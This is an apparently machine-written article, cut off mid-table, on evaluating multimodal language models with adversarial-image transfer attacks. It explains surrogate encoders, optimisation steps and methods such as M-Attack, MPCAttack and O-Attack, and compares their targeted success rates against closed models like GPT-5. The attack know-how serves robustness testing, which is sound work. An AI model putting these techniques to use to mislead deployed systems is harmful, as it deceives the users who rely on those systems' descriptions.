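# Testing the black-box robustness of multimodal language models: what transfer attacks miss about newer training and abilities

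## How multimodal models are built and trained, and how a transfer attack tests them

A multimodal language model takes text and images, and sometimes video or audio, and answers in text. These models caption photographs, read charts and documents, and operate software from screenshots. Like older image classifiers, they are vulnerable to small changes in an image's pixel values, computed to make the model describe something that is not in the picture. An image altered this way is called an adversarial image, and a model is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct despite the changes.

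Anyone with a model's weights can search for such pictures directly. But many widely used models are closed. A company runs them on its own servers, and outsiders can send a picture and read the answer but cannot inspect the network. The usual test for a closed model is a transfer attack, in which the tester computes the altered picture on open models, called surrogates, and then sends it to the closed model, called the target. Whether this works depends on how similarly the surrogates and the target process images.

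### From pixels to an answer

A colour photograph of a bird, 224 pixels on each side, is stored as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Most multimodal models pass these numbers through a visual encoder, an adapter and a language model to produce an answer. *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) bases its attack on this three-stage description.

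The visual encoder is usually a vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels, flattens each patch into a list of numbers, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). The bird photograph gives 196 patches. Further layers then let the vectors exchange information, so that the vector for a yellow patch comes to reflect that the patch is part of a bird's beak. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens. Developers seldom train an encoder from scratch. They often start from CLIP, a pair of networks (one for images, one for text) trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

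The adapter converts these vectors into a form that the language model can use. BLIP-2, an influential early model, uses an adapter called the Q-Former to condense the encoder's output into 32 vectors of 768 numbers each. InternVL3, a newer family of open models, uses a plain two-layer network instead. It first cuts the number of visual tokens to a quarter, which leaves 256 for each image tile of 448 by 448 pixels (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *InternVL3*). This design passes on much more of the picture than the Q-Former does.

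Finally, the language model receives the converted vectors and the words of the question as one sequence. It produces the answer piece by piece, basing each piece on the image vectors, the question and the answer so far.

In this design, the language model receives the image encoder's vectors, not the pixels. If the encoder turns the altered image of a bird into vectors that normally go with a crocodile, the language model will reason competently about a crocodile. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, built their main attack on this dependence. It disrupts the image vectors, which makes the text generated from them worse.

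### What an attacker may change, and what an attacker knows

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change the image, because replacing the bird with a crocodile would change the model's answer without testing its robustness. This limit, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The altered image is x + δ, where x is the original, δ is the perturbation, and no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. Most of the studies discussed here use ε = 16/255, or 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel value of 120 may become anything from 104 to 136. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all 150,528 of them at once, raising some and lowering others.

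Changes within a budget of 16/255 can be noticeable. When Dong and colleagues sent 100 images altered within this budget to Microsoft's Bing Chat, the service refused 30 of them because it detected noise. Zhao, Pang and colleagues tested a range of budgets on one model in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (NeurIPS 2023). As the budget grew, the attack's effect levelled off but image quality kept falling, so they suggested 8/255 as a sensible balance.

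To find a good perturbation, the attacker chooses a quantity to increase, such as the distance between the encoder's vectors for the altered and original images. The gradient of that quantity shows whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower it. The attacker moves each value a little in the direction that raises the quantity, brings any value that has left the budget back within it, and repeats. Li and colleagues used 30 such steps, and Dong and colleagues used 500. Computing the gradient of any such quantity requires the network's weights, and testers differ in which models' weights they have.

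In a white-box test, the tester has the target model's architecture and weights and computes the gradient directly on it. This is the most thorough kind of test, but only the developer can run it on a closed model.

A query-based test needs no weights, only patience. The tester sends the target many slightly different versions of the image and estimates the gradient from the answers. Zhao and colleagues do it like this. Let s(x) be the similarity between the target's answer to image x and the answer that the attacker wants. Draw N random directions u₁ to u_N, take a small step of size σ along each, and compute

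gradient of s at x ≈ (1 / Nσ) × Σ [s(x + σuₙ) − s(x)] × uₙ

Each direction gets a positive weight if it brought the answer closer to the wanted one and a negative weight if it moved the answer away. Every term in the sum requires another query to the target, which costs money, and the company that runs the target may notice the traffic.

A transfer test takes its gradients from surrogate models and need not query the target until the altered image is finished. It has become the standard way to probe closed models because it takes few resources, is repeatable and is hard to detect in advance. However, Zhao and colleagues state that transfer works only as well as the surrogate resembles the target. They also combine transfer with a query-based attack, using the transferred image as the starting point for the queries.

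Attacks differ in aim as well as access. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any answer that the tester's criterion counts as wrong. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model describes a different image that the attacker chose. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, BLIP-2 correctly captioned a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado. After the picture was perturbed to make the model describe a sketch of a Porsche, BLIP-2 reported a pencil drawing of a sports car.

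Judging by success rates, the untargeted aim is easier, but it is awkward to pursue against models that answer in free text. An image classifier has one correct label for the bird, and an attacker can push the network away from that label, but many different captions can be correct. Dong and colleagues point out that if an attacker only makes one correct description less likely, the model can switch to another, and the attack has achieved nothing. When they attacked whole models, they therefore steered the surrogates towards a specific wrong sentence, though they counted any misidentified main object as a success. An attack can thus have a targeted objective and an untargeted success criterion, and readers need to know both to interpret its success rate.

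### Training recipes, from frozen parts to joint training

Two models with the same three-component layout can be trained in very different ways. The training recipe specifies which components the developers train, on what data and in what order. A component that keeps its earlier weights throughout training is called frozen.

*BLIP-2* (2023) is the classic example of freezing nearly all of a multimodal model. It connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model and trains only the Q-Former between them, in two stages. In the first stage, the Q-Former works with the frozen encoder and learns to extract the visual information most relevant to the accompanying text. In the second, it feeds its output to the frozen language model and learns to produce vectors from which that model can generate the right words. The method was appealing because leaving the two largest components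 untrained saved compute.

MiniGPT-4 went further in the same direction. It reuses the same type of encoder and keeps the Q-Former frozen too, so that a single linear layer, one matrix multiplication, is all that its developers trained. Later models went the other way. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL train all three components, and their training data include sets of several images and video. MiniCPM-o also trains everything and adds further encoders and decoders so that the model can take in and produce audio. Li and colleagues compiled the configurations of the models that they attacked, and the main ones look like this:

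| Model | Visual encoder | Adapter | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | EVA-G, frozen | Q-Former, trained | OPT or FlanT5, frozen |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-G, frozen | Q-Former, frozen; one linear layer, trained | Vicuna 13B, frozen |
| LLaVA-OneVision | SigLIP, trained | two-layer network, trained | Qwen2, trained |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen's own vision transformer, trained | two-layer network, trained | Qwen2.5, trained |
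| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | SigLIP, trained | resampler, trained | Qwen2.5, trained |
| InternVL3 | InternViT, trained | two-layer network, trained | Qwen2.5, trained |

(EVA-G, SigLIP and InternViT are pretrained encoders of the same general kind as CLIP's; the names in the last column are text-only language models.)

Models with the same name can be trained differently. Li and colleagues also tested versions of BLIP-2 whose encoder was trained further, together with the Q-Former, on a captioning dataset, so it is no longer useful to call them frozen-encoder models. A result reported for "BLIP-2" could therefore come from a version with a frozen encoder or from one whose encoder was trained further.

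The last four rows of the table also match in which components are frozen, but InternVL3 differs from Qwen2.5-VL in the order of training. Zhu and colleagues call the usual pipeline post-hoc because developers first finish a text-only language model and then adapt it to images, often freezing some layers and releasing them later. InternVL3 combines these steps, which is called native multimodal training. Its pre-training uses about 50 billion tokens of text-only data and 150 billion tokens of image-text data together from the beginning, and it updates every parameter in all three components at once.

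InternVL3's training loss counts only errors on text tokens, so the model never has to predict the image. But the correction for a badly predicted word passes back through the language model and the adapter into the encoder, which shifts the encoder's features towards whatever helps the language model choose the next word. In BLIP-2, the correction stops at the Q-Former, so the encoder does not change.

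### "Native" and "encoder-free" are different properties

A native multimodal model can still have a separate part for vision. InternVL3 has a visual encoder, an adapter and a language model, the same layout as its predecessors. Zhu and colleagues say that their method could train a model from scratch, but to save computation they started from an already trained encoder and an already trained text-only language model; only the adapter began with random weights. Li and colleagues write that InternVL3 mixes data of different kinds throughout its entire training, which is true of the joint stage but overlooks the earlier, separate training of the encoder and the language model.

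An "encoder-free" model feeds image patches straight into its main network, without a separately pretrained visual encoder. The term describes a model's architecture, whereas "native" describes how developers train it. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) gives the earlier model Fuyu as the standard example of an encoder-free model. In Fuyu, one linear projection resizes each patch's list of numbers, and the language model does everything else.

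A current example is Gemma 4 12B, an open model that Google released in 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes it as an encoder-free design that integrates vision and audio directly to reduce latency and memory use. *Google/gemma-4-12B-it*, vLLM's guide to running the model, says that lightweight linear layers project raw image patches and audio waveforms into the space the main network works in. Other sizes in the family still use separate encoders. Google's *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide* mentions vision models of 150 million and 550 million parameters for them, so a robustness result reported only for "Gemma 4" doesn't identify which design was tested. As the table shows, many developers had stopped freezing their separate encoders well before Gemma 4, although Google's guide describes traditional multimodal models as having frozen ones.

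A multimodal model trained without a visual encoder can learn to do the encoder's work inside its language model. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained two series of models, one with a pretrained encoder and one without, on the same data and with the same settings. In the encoder-free models, the loss on image data fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. Across that drop, the share of attention going to visual tokens at layer 12 of the encoder-free model with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.217 to 0.645, close to the level of the matching model with an encoder. They hypothesize that the loss falls slowly at first because visual tokens carry no useful information, so the text positions don't attend to them, and because only the text produces a training signal, tokens that get no attention improve very slowly. After the drop, the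 early layers of the main network transform visual tokens much sooner than in the models with an encoder, and so take over the encoder's role.

A pretrained encoder's contribution seems to come from its weights rather than its architecture. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) scored the same texts while the model had the real image, the image with its patches shuffled, or a uniform blank. Shuffling keeps the content of each patch but destroys the arrangement, so comparing it with the real image isolates layout information, which turned out to be what the encoder supplies. An encoder with the same architecture but without the pretrained weights extracted no more from the image than a simple linear embedding did. Training was fairly short (8 billion tokens), and all the encoder-free models in the study were still far behind on layout at that stage, so longer training could change this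 result.

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues still described a pretrained encoder as the normal choice for multimodal models. They predict that encoder-free models will match those with pretrained encoders at around 6 × 10²¹ floating-point operations of training, far fewer than developers now use to train a flagship model. But they extrapolated this figure from smaller models, and they expect matching performance to take considerably more training for captioning, the task that most robustness studies use. An evaluator of a closed model usually cannot tell which kind it is. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI has claimed to process all kinds of input within a single network but has not explained how in its public reports.

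### The first tests, in 2023

Evaluators now test these newer designs with methods developed on older ones. Zhao and colleagues attacked six open models, including BLIP-2, LLaVA (an early model that joins encoder and language model through a simple projection) and MiniGPT-4. They took photographs from ImageNet, assigned each a random target caption, and used an image generator to make a picture from that caption. They then altered the photograph until a surrogate encoder gave it nearly the same vector as the generated picture. Finally, they asked each of the six models what the altered photograph contained and measured how similar the answer was to the target caption.

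With MiniGPT-4, the average similarity rose from 0.417 for clean images to 0.522 for transferred ones, and to 0.614 after queries were used to refine them. With LLaVA, the transferred images barely raised the score (0.388 to 0.400), but queries raised it to 0.542. LLaVA could evidently be misled, even though the images computed on the surrogates did not transfer to it. A tester who ran only the transfer attack would have overestimated the model's robustness. These similarity scores have no natural threshold for a successful attack, so they cannot be converted into a success rate.

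Researchers began testing closed models within months. In September 2023 Dong and colleagues attacked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which had just begun to accept images. They altered 100 pictures within a budget of 16/255 and asked Bard to describe them. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong, not if it gave a wrong colour or count or invented a detail. Images computed on three visual encoders (a plain vision transformer, CLIP's and BLIP-2's) succeeded in 22% of cases, compared with 10% for images computed on three whole multimodal models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4).

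That gap has shaped much of the later work. Dong and colleagues suggest that visual encoders resemble each other across models, while a commercial language model is much larger than the open ones and differs from them more. They think a perturbation tuned to the whole open model therefore picks up features that the target lacks. This is a reasonable guess, and they present it as one, but the experiment does not isolate this cause because the two attacks also had different objectives. One pushed image vectors away from the original, and the other pulled the output towards a fixed sentence.

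They also checked the choice of encoders. CLIP's encoder alone gave 5%, each of the other two alone gave 0%, pairs gave 10% to 15%, and all three together gave 20%. This trend fits the general experience that several surrogates work better than one, but the check used only 20 images, so each image accounts for five percentage points.

Dong and colleagues then tried the same 100 images on other services. The success rate was 45% on GPT-4V, 26% on Bing Chat and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE Bot. They concluded that Bard was the most robust of the four. The order of Bard and Bing Chat is less secure than it looks, because Bing Chat refused 30 of the images. It got 37% of the 70 it answered wrong, against 23% for Bard, which refused only five. The tester decides whether a refusal counts for or against a model. The attack also tests a whole service, including the filters around the model. Bard had at least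 two filters, one for faces and one for violent or pornographic images.

These results have held up well enough as historical evidence that small, bounded image changes computed on open encoders could mislead closed commercial models that the attackers knew nothing about. The percentages come from tests on 100 images in one autumn, using services that have long been replaced.

### Where the evidence stayed behind

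Li and colleagues criticize prior robustness studies for mostly evaluating early models such as BLIP, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, and leaving newer models with more elaborate training largely unexplored. For example, *AnyAttack* (2024), a method that trains a network to generate perturbations and that later papers often use for comparison, reported its open-model results on five systems, including CLIP, BLIP and BLIP-2.

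Taken literally, the complaint is now too strong. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, March 2026; a different group, despite the shared surname) introduces an attack and tests it on targets including Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, the reasoning model GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and GPT-5. It also reports results for older attacks on the same models. One of these, M-Attack, which computes its images on several CLIP encoders, reached a targeted success rate of 68.1% on InternVL3-8B and 17.3% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both are 2025 models of similar size, and both had all their components trained. So a model being newer does not predict whether an attack will succeed more or less often, and adding newer targets to a results table does not explain the differences between them. A narrower complaint still holds, that few studies have compared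 targets by training recipe.

There are good reasons to expect the training recipe to affect whether an attack transfers. When a developer freezes a public encoder, the first stage of the target model is identical to one that anyone can download. An attacker who guesses the right encoder therefore has white-box access to that stage, whichever language model it feeds into. If the developer trains the encoder further, the two are no longer identical. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that a perturbation computed in the feature space of a single kind of model overfits the peculiarities of that space, so it may stop working once the encoder changes. How much further training that would take has to be measured, since an encoder that starts from public weights may well stay close to them.

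The adapter also makes it harder to predict whether an attack will transfer. A perturbation that changes the encoder's output must also change the adapter's output, and an adapter that condenses an image into 32 vectors may not keep the same information as one that condenses it less, into 256. Joint training adds to the uncertainty because it changes the encoder and adapter together. These differences could make a model more or less robust. Training on more varied data, for example, might give an encoder sturdier features, or it might teach the encoder to rely on fine detail, such as small print and chart axes, that a perturbation can easily spoil.

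Transfer is most uncertain for encoder-free models. They have no separate encoder for the surrogate to resemble, and the early layers of a large network learn to represent images instead. Attack images computed on CLIP may fail against such a model, or they may work anyway if different networks converge on similar visual features. Li and colleagues' experiments cannot settle this question because every open model they attacked has a separate visual encoder.

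## Choosing surrogate models and attacks on the visual encoder

Before testing a closed model, a tester has to choose which open networks, called surrogates, to compute the altered image on, and how the alteration should change their features. Most recent attacks on the visual encoder change the image until a surrogate's encoder gives it nearly the same features as some other image. Testers hope the closed model's encoder will do the same. These attacks differ in which encoders and layers they use, and papers offer different explanations for why they so often fail to transfer. A separate group of attacks targets the stage where the model connects image features to language.

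### The objective and one optimisation step

Let t be the image whose content the model should report, and f the surrogate's encoder. The attack looks for the perturbation δ of the original image x that makes

cos( f(x + δ), f(t) )

as large as possible within the budget ε. The cosine of two vectors a and b is a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

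CLIP also has a text encoder, so an attacker could drop the target image t and match the altered image to a caption instead. Zhao and colleagues tried both. On one CLIP encoder, a picture generated from the target caption had a similarity of 0.313 to that caption. An image altered to match the picture reached 0.302, while one altered to match the caption directly reached 0.570, far above the generated picture's score. This suggests that the perturbation exploits peculiarities of the surrogate, and according to later work, matching image to image transferred better.

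One step of the optimisation works as follows. Suppose x shows a bird and t a crocodile. The encoder turns x + δ and t into vectors, and the tester computes their cosine and its gradient g, which has one entry for every pixel value. The update is

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε )

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount α. With the common setting of α = 1/255 and ε = 16/255, a pixel value that began at 120 and is now 135 can rise to 136, but clipping keeps it there if the next gradient is also positive. The tester repeats this with a new gradient each time, often for 300 steps. A pixel value can reach the limit in 16 steps, but the gradient changes as the features move, and many values reverse direction along the way.

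All five attacks below use this loop or a close variant. Some add momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients so that one odd gradient does not reverse the search's direction.

### From one encoder to several

AttackVLM, from Zhao and colleagues' 2023 study, is the basic attack on the visual encoder. It compares whole images using one pretrained encoder, such as CLIP's. It is also very fast, taking around 0.6 seconds per image on a small CLIP encoder. Its images transferred to some open models but barely affected others, as the similarity scores for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA showed.

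Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined attacks of this type that had failed on commercial models. The perturbations looked close to uniform noise, with little recognisable detail. The models often detected something but could not identify it. For failed AttackVLM images, 45% of Gemini 2.0's answers were vague, with words like "blurry" or "abstract", compared with 6% of GPT-4o's.

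Their own method, M-Attack, makes two changes. At every step, it takes a random crop covering between half and all of the altered image, enlarges it to full size, and matches it to the target image or a crop of the target. Any large piece of the picture must therefore resemble the crocodile, which pushes recognisable detail into the perturbation. M-Attack also averages the cosine similarity over three CLIP encoders with different patch sizes. Smaller patches contribute fine detail and larger ones overall structure, and a change that works on all three encoders is less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

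When Li, Zhao and colleagues compared versions of the attack, matching whole images without crops gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the target models. So a tester should not choose between attacks by how well they do on the surrogates.

FOA-Attack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), also matches parts of the image. An encoder produces a vector for each patch and a summary vector for the whole picture, and two images can have matching summaries even when their patches differ. FOA-Attack keeps the cosine similarity between summaries and adds a second term that groups each image's patch vectors into clusters. It compares the two images' clusters by optimal transport, which pairs up two sets with the smallest total difference between pairs. It also adjusts each surrogate's weight during optimisation.

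### Surrogates with different training

Every CLIP encoder is trained on images paired with captions. Li, Xu and colleagues, who developed MPCAttack, think this shared training is the main weakness of earlier methods, because each way of training an encoder captures only part of what is in an image.

MPCAttack uses three CLIP encoders and two networks trained differently. DINOv2 learned from images alone, while InternVL3-1B is a small multimodal model whose encoder was trained jointly with a language model. MPCAttack scales the features from each type of training to length one, so that none dominates, and joins them into one long vector. Its loss rewards similarity to the target image and penalises similarity to the original.

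MPCAttack also uses text. InternVL3-1B describes each image, CLIP's text encoder turns the descriptions into vectors, and the attack blends these with CLIP's image features at 40% text to 60% image. Using image features alone worked less well. This does not contradict Zhao and colleagues, who used text to replace the target image rather than supplement it.

### Late layers, chosen with centred kernel alignment

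*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces O-Attack, which still uses CLIP but matches several late layers of its encoder at once. Previous attacks matched only the output of the last layer.

To decide which layers are suitable they needed a way to compare layers whose vectors may differ in length and share no common axes. They used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Put the same n images through both layers, write the features as the rows of two matrices X and Y, and subtract each column's average. Then

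CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the same as making a table for each layer of how similar it considers every pair of images, and taking the cosine between the two tables. The result lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose three layers each output a single number for each of three images. Layer A gives 2, −1, −1, and layer B gives −20, 10, 10. Both separate the first image from the other two, and their CKA is 1 despite the different scale and sign. Layer C gives 1, 1, −2, which separates the third image instead, and its CKA with layer A is only 0.25.

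Nie and colleagues ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP encoders and two open multimodal models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and measured how similar their last five layers were. Neighbouring late layers of one encoder could have similarity scores above 0.9. The closest match between a surrogate and a target model was not always between their final layers. In the largest CLIP encoder, some late layers before the final one resembled InternVL-3.5's late layers more closely than the two models' final layers resembled each other. An attack restricted to the final layer would not use these closer matches.

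O-Attack therefore averages its objective over the last 15 layers of the largest CLIP encoder and the last four layers of two smaller ones. It passes each layer's output through the encoder's final projection to put all the features in the same space. During optimisation, it switches off random parts of the encoders, gradually more of them, and penalises perturbations whose scores vary a lot between encoders or between crops. It normally uses ten crops per step. It also pulls the image towards captions of the target image and away from captions of the original. GPT writes these captions in advance.

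CKA plays a modest role in the attack itself. Nie and colleagues use it to choose layers by comparing each surrogate's layers with that surrogate's own last layer, without involving the target model. They also caution that a high CKA does not guarantee how an unseen model will respond to a perturbation.

### Average results

Two sets of experiments compare these attacks on the same footing, one by Li, Xu and colleagues and the other by Nie and colleagues. Both allow changes of up to 16/255 (success falls with smaller budgets) and use a judge model to compare what the target model writes about the altered image with what it writes about the target image. A similarity above 0.5 counts as success. The average targeted success rates, in per cent, were:

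| Attack | MPCAttack study, 4 open models | MPCAttack study, 4 closed models | O-Attack study, 10 commercial models | O-Attack study, 14 other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 44.1 | 44.5 | 36.2 | 49.1 |
| FOA-Attack | 48.6 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| MPCAttack | 63.3 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 71.5 |
| O-Attack | not tested | not tested | 77.1 | 81.7 |

Neither comparison includes AttackVLM. The other methods rank in the same order in every column, which is reassuring, although each study's own method ranks first.

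Attack success rates depend heavily on the protocol and the choice of pictures. Li, Zhao and colleagues reported more than 90% for M-Attack on GPT-4o, while Li, Xu and colleagues measured 57.6%. When Li, Xu and colleagues switched from ImageNet photographs to captioned pictures from Flickr, and used the human captions as the reference, MPCAttack's average on the four closed models fell from 63.4% to 19.1%. To find out whether a model is unusually robust, a tester needs to run an established attack on other models under the same protocol.

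### Two explanations of weak transfer

Both groups think that perturbations fail to transfer because they overfit the surrogates. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which part of the gradient is specific to the surrogate, and following it helps on the surrogate but doesn't reliably help on other models. To address this, Li, Xu and colleagues would add surrogates with different training, while Nie and colleagues would instead make better use of the existing ones.

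M-Attack's results were uneven, 68.1% on InternVL3-8B and 17.3% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and MPCAttack raised them to 88.7% and 32.5%. These gains are some evidence for using surrogates with different training, but MPCAttack also changes the loss and the use of text, so the gains cannot be attributed to the surrogates alone.

Li, Xu and colleagues report a more useful test in their supplement. They gave the mixed surrogates to M-Attack and FOA-Attack and left the rest of those methods alone. The targeted success rates, in per cent, are below, with the averages for the mixed versions calculated from the four columns:

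| Attack and surrogates | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5 | GLM-4.1V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, CLIP only | 17.3 | 68.1 | 59.9 | 31.0 | 44.1 |
| M-Attack, mixed | 24.2 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 33.0 | 51.6 |
| FOA-Attack, CLIP only | 20.0 | 72.3 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| FOA-Attack, mixed | 32.7 | 84.3 | 72.9 | 42.4 | 58.1 |
| MPCAttack, mixed | 32.5 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 58.2 | 63.3 |

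Mixing surrogates with different training helped on every model, by an average of 7.5 points for M-Attack and 9.5 for FOA-Attack. The gain depended on the target model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, FOA-Attack with mixed surrogates did as well as MPCAttack, which suggests that the surrogates mattered most there. On GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, mixed surrogates added only two to four points, and MPCAttack's way of combining them, together with its text features, added at least 16 more.

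The 88.7% in the InternVL3-8B column is not evidence of transfer to an unseen encoder, because one of the mixed surrogates, InternVL3-1B, is from the same family. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which attacks several of the same models, lists InternViT as the family's visual encoder. The two models' copies of the encoder may differ, since InternVL3's joint training updates it along with the rest of the model, but they are closely related.

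This overlap inflates MPCAttack's average more than its lead over FOA-Attack. Without InternVL3-8B, the average falls from 63.3% to 54.9%, while the lead falls only from 14.7 points to 14.2. MPCAttack's largest improvement over M-Attack was on GLM-4.1V, which is not from the InternVL3 family. MPCAttack also beat M-Attack on all four closed models, raising success from 67.6% to 88.0% on GPT-5 but only from 3.5% to 8.2% on Claude 3.5.

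Nie and colleagues' results show that CLIP encoders alone can do much better than Li, Xu and colleagues' account suggests. O-Attack used the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack and FOA-Attack, and averaged 77.1% on the ten commercial models, against 64.6% for MPCAttack. M-Attack-V2, a later version of M-Attack, uses several crops per step and four CLIP encoders. It averaged 65.5%, about the same as MPCAttack.

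However, these attacks did not cost the same. Nie and colleagues timed them on one graphics card and gave success rates on six of the commercial models:

| Attack | Surrogates | Seconds per image | Average success on six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 3 CLIP | 284 | 46.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 CLIP | 283 | 69.2% |
| MPCAttack | 3 CLIP, DINOv2, InternVL3-1B | 79 | 69.7% |
| O-Attack, 3 crops | 3 CLIP | 86 | 71.7% |
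| O-Attack, 10 crops | 3 CLIP | 245 | 81.4% |

(The timing table counts six surrogates for MPCAttack, but both groups' lists name five.)

O-Attack's lead of nearly 12 points comes from a version that takes three times as long as MPCAttack. At roughly equal time, the lead is 2 points. The three-crop rates are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 images for each model, so a 2-point gap could easily be chance. CLIP encoders used well and a mixed set of surrogates are therefore close to tied at equal time. M-Attack-V2 also suggests that CLIP alone has no clear advantage at equal time, since it needed more than three times as long as MPCAttack to reach the same rate.

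The comparison with FOA-Attack is better evidence for Nie and colleagues. Both attacks used the same three encoders, and FOA-Attack took slightly longer to run, yet O-Attack succeeded 35 points more often. Some of that gap comes from the captions, which FOA-Attack does not use, but without them O-Attack still averaged 64.2%, 18 points above FOA-Attack. With the captions kept and the random switching-off disabled, adding the late layers raised the average from 60.7% to 71.2%. The late layers therefore contribute to the improvement, though the captions contribute more (about 17 points in the full method).

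*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, by Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), offers support from much more distant surrogates, three ordinary image classifiers with no language training. Five closed multimodal models classified 79.2% of clean images correctly on average. Using the three classifiers as surrogates, an attack with plain momentum lowered this to 74.7%, while the new method lowered it to 47.5%. Before each update, the new method samples 20 nearby images, moving each time in the direction suggested by the last gradient, and averages the gradients. This takes far more computation per update than plain momentum, but the extra computation doesn't fully explain the improvement. In a separate test on image classifiers, with attacks computed on one surrogate, guided sampling also beat unguided random sampling by 79.9%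 to 63.7%. These attacks were untargeted, which is easier, so the result may not carry over to making a model describe a chosen image.

Some independent evidence also supports mixing. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) attacked CLIP using surrogates trained only on ImageNet classification, and adding more of them improved the attack. The method also queries the target model during the attack, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the images would transfer without queries.

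Poor use of the surrogates seems to explain more of the weak transfer in the earlier attacks than the surrogates' single type of training does. With the same set of CLIP encoders, M-Attack reached 36% on the commercial models and O-Attack reached 77%, so the single type of training cannot have been what held M-Attack at 36%. Mixed surrogates still helped both older attacks on all four open models, and MPCAttack achieves a lot with little computing time. Running O-Attack's optimisation on MPCAttack's surrogates, at equal computing time, would properly separate the two explanations, but neither paper reports this experiment.

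### Checking what the surrogates and the target model share

As the InternVL3 case shows, a tester can easily mistake a closely related model for an unseen one. To avoid this, a tester can record each open network's visual encoder, the published weights that encoder started from, and whether the network's developers trained the encoder further. This applies to multimodal surrogates as well as plain encoders, because a model such as InternVL3-1B contains a visual encoder even though its name doesn't indicate one.

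The possible relationships run from almost identical to unknown:

| Relationship | Example | What a successful attack shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same encoder and weights | A frozen public CLIP encoder in the target model, and the same encoder as surrogate | The attack survives the adapter and the language model; for the encoder this is a white-box test |
| Same family | InternVL3-1B as surrogate, InternVL3-8B as target model | The attack transfers between related models |
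| Same type of training, different weights | A small CLIP encoder as surrogate, a larger CLIP encoder in the target model | The attack transfers between encoders trained on images and captions |
| Different training | DINOv2 as surrogate, a CLIP encoder in the target model | The attack transfers between types of training |
| Unknown | Any surrogate, a closed model as target | The attack works on this service, for reasons that remain open |

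Testing both models that share the surrogate's encoder and models that don't is informative as long as the results stay separate. *Grounding-Driven Attack*, for example, computes its images on CLIP ViT-L/14 and tests LLaVA, which uses that encoder, alongside models with quite different encoders. An average over both kinds mostly reflects how many of the tested models have encoders related to the surrogate.

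When the weights of both networks are public, the tester can compare them directly to see whether the target model's encoder is still the published one, instead of relying on its name. If the encoder has changed, CKA on about a thousand ordinary photographs gives a rough measure of how much, provided that each network receives the images at its own resolution and with its own preprocessing. Comparing several late layers helps, because the final pair alone may understate the similarity.

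Two encoders could have high CKA similarity on ordinary photographs and still react differently to a perturbation. A more direct check is to run the altered images through the target model's encoder and see whether their features have moved towards those of the target image. If they have, the attack has worked on the encoder, regardless of what text the model then generates.

None of this is possible for truly closed models, but some models offered through a paid interface also have public weights. Nie and colleagues accessed two of these, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, this way and grouped them with the commercial models, but a tester can look up their encoders. For GPT-5 or Claude, a tester can only record the encoder as "unknown", and it can change without notice when the company updates the model.

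### Building and testing a surrogate set

The three CLIP encoders that M-Attack uses are a sensible starting point. MPCAttack and O-Attack also use them, so results will be comparable. There is also some evidence that newer encoders are not always better surrogates. When Li, Xu and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP2, a newer family of encoders also trained on images and text, transfer got worse. Replacing DINOv2 with its successor made little difference, while using a larger InternVL3 surrogate helped.

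Next, the tester can add one encoder trained only on images and one taken from a small multimodal model outside the target model's family. For example, InternVL3-1B would not qualify for a test of InternVL3-8B. A closed model's family is unknown, so surrogates from more than one developer are worth keeping.

Testers should measure whether the additions are worth including by leaving out one type of training at a time. Li, Xu and colleagues tried a version of this and found that removing CLIP weakened the attack most. But CLIP supplied three of their five encoders and also the text features, so removing it takes away much more than one type of image training. Testers should also keep the amount of computation fixed. Otherwise, a smaller set may do worse simply because fewer networks contributed gradients.

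A fairer comparison gives every version the same time per image, for example 80 seconds on the same graphics card:

| Version | Surrogates | Use of the time saved |
|---|---|---|
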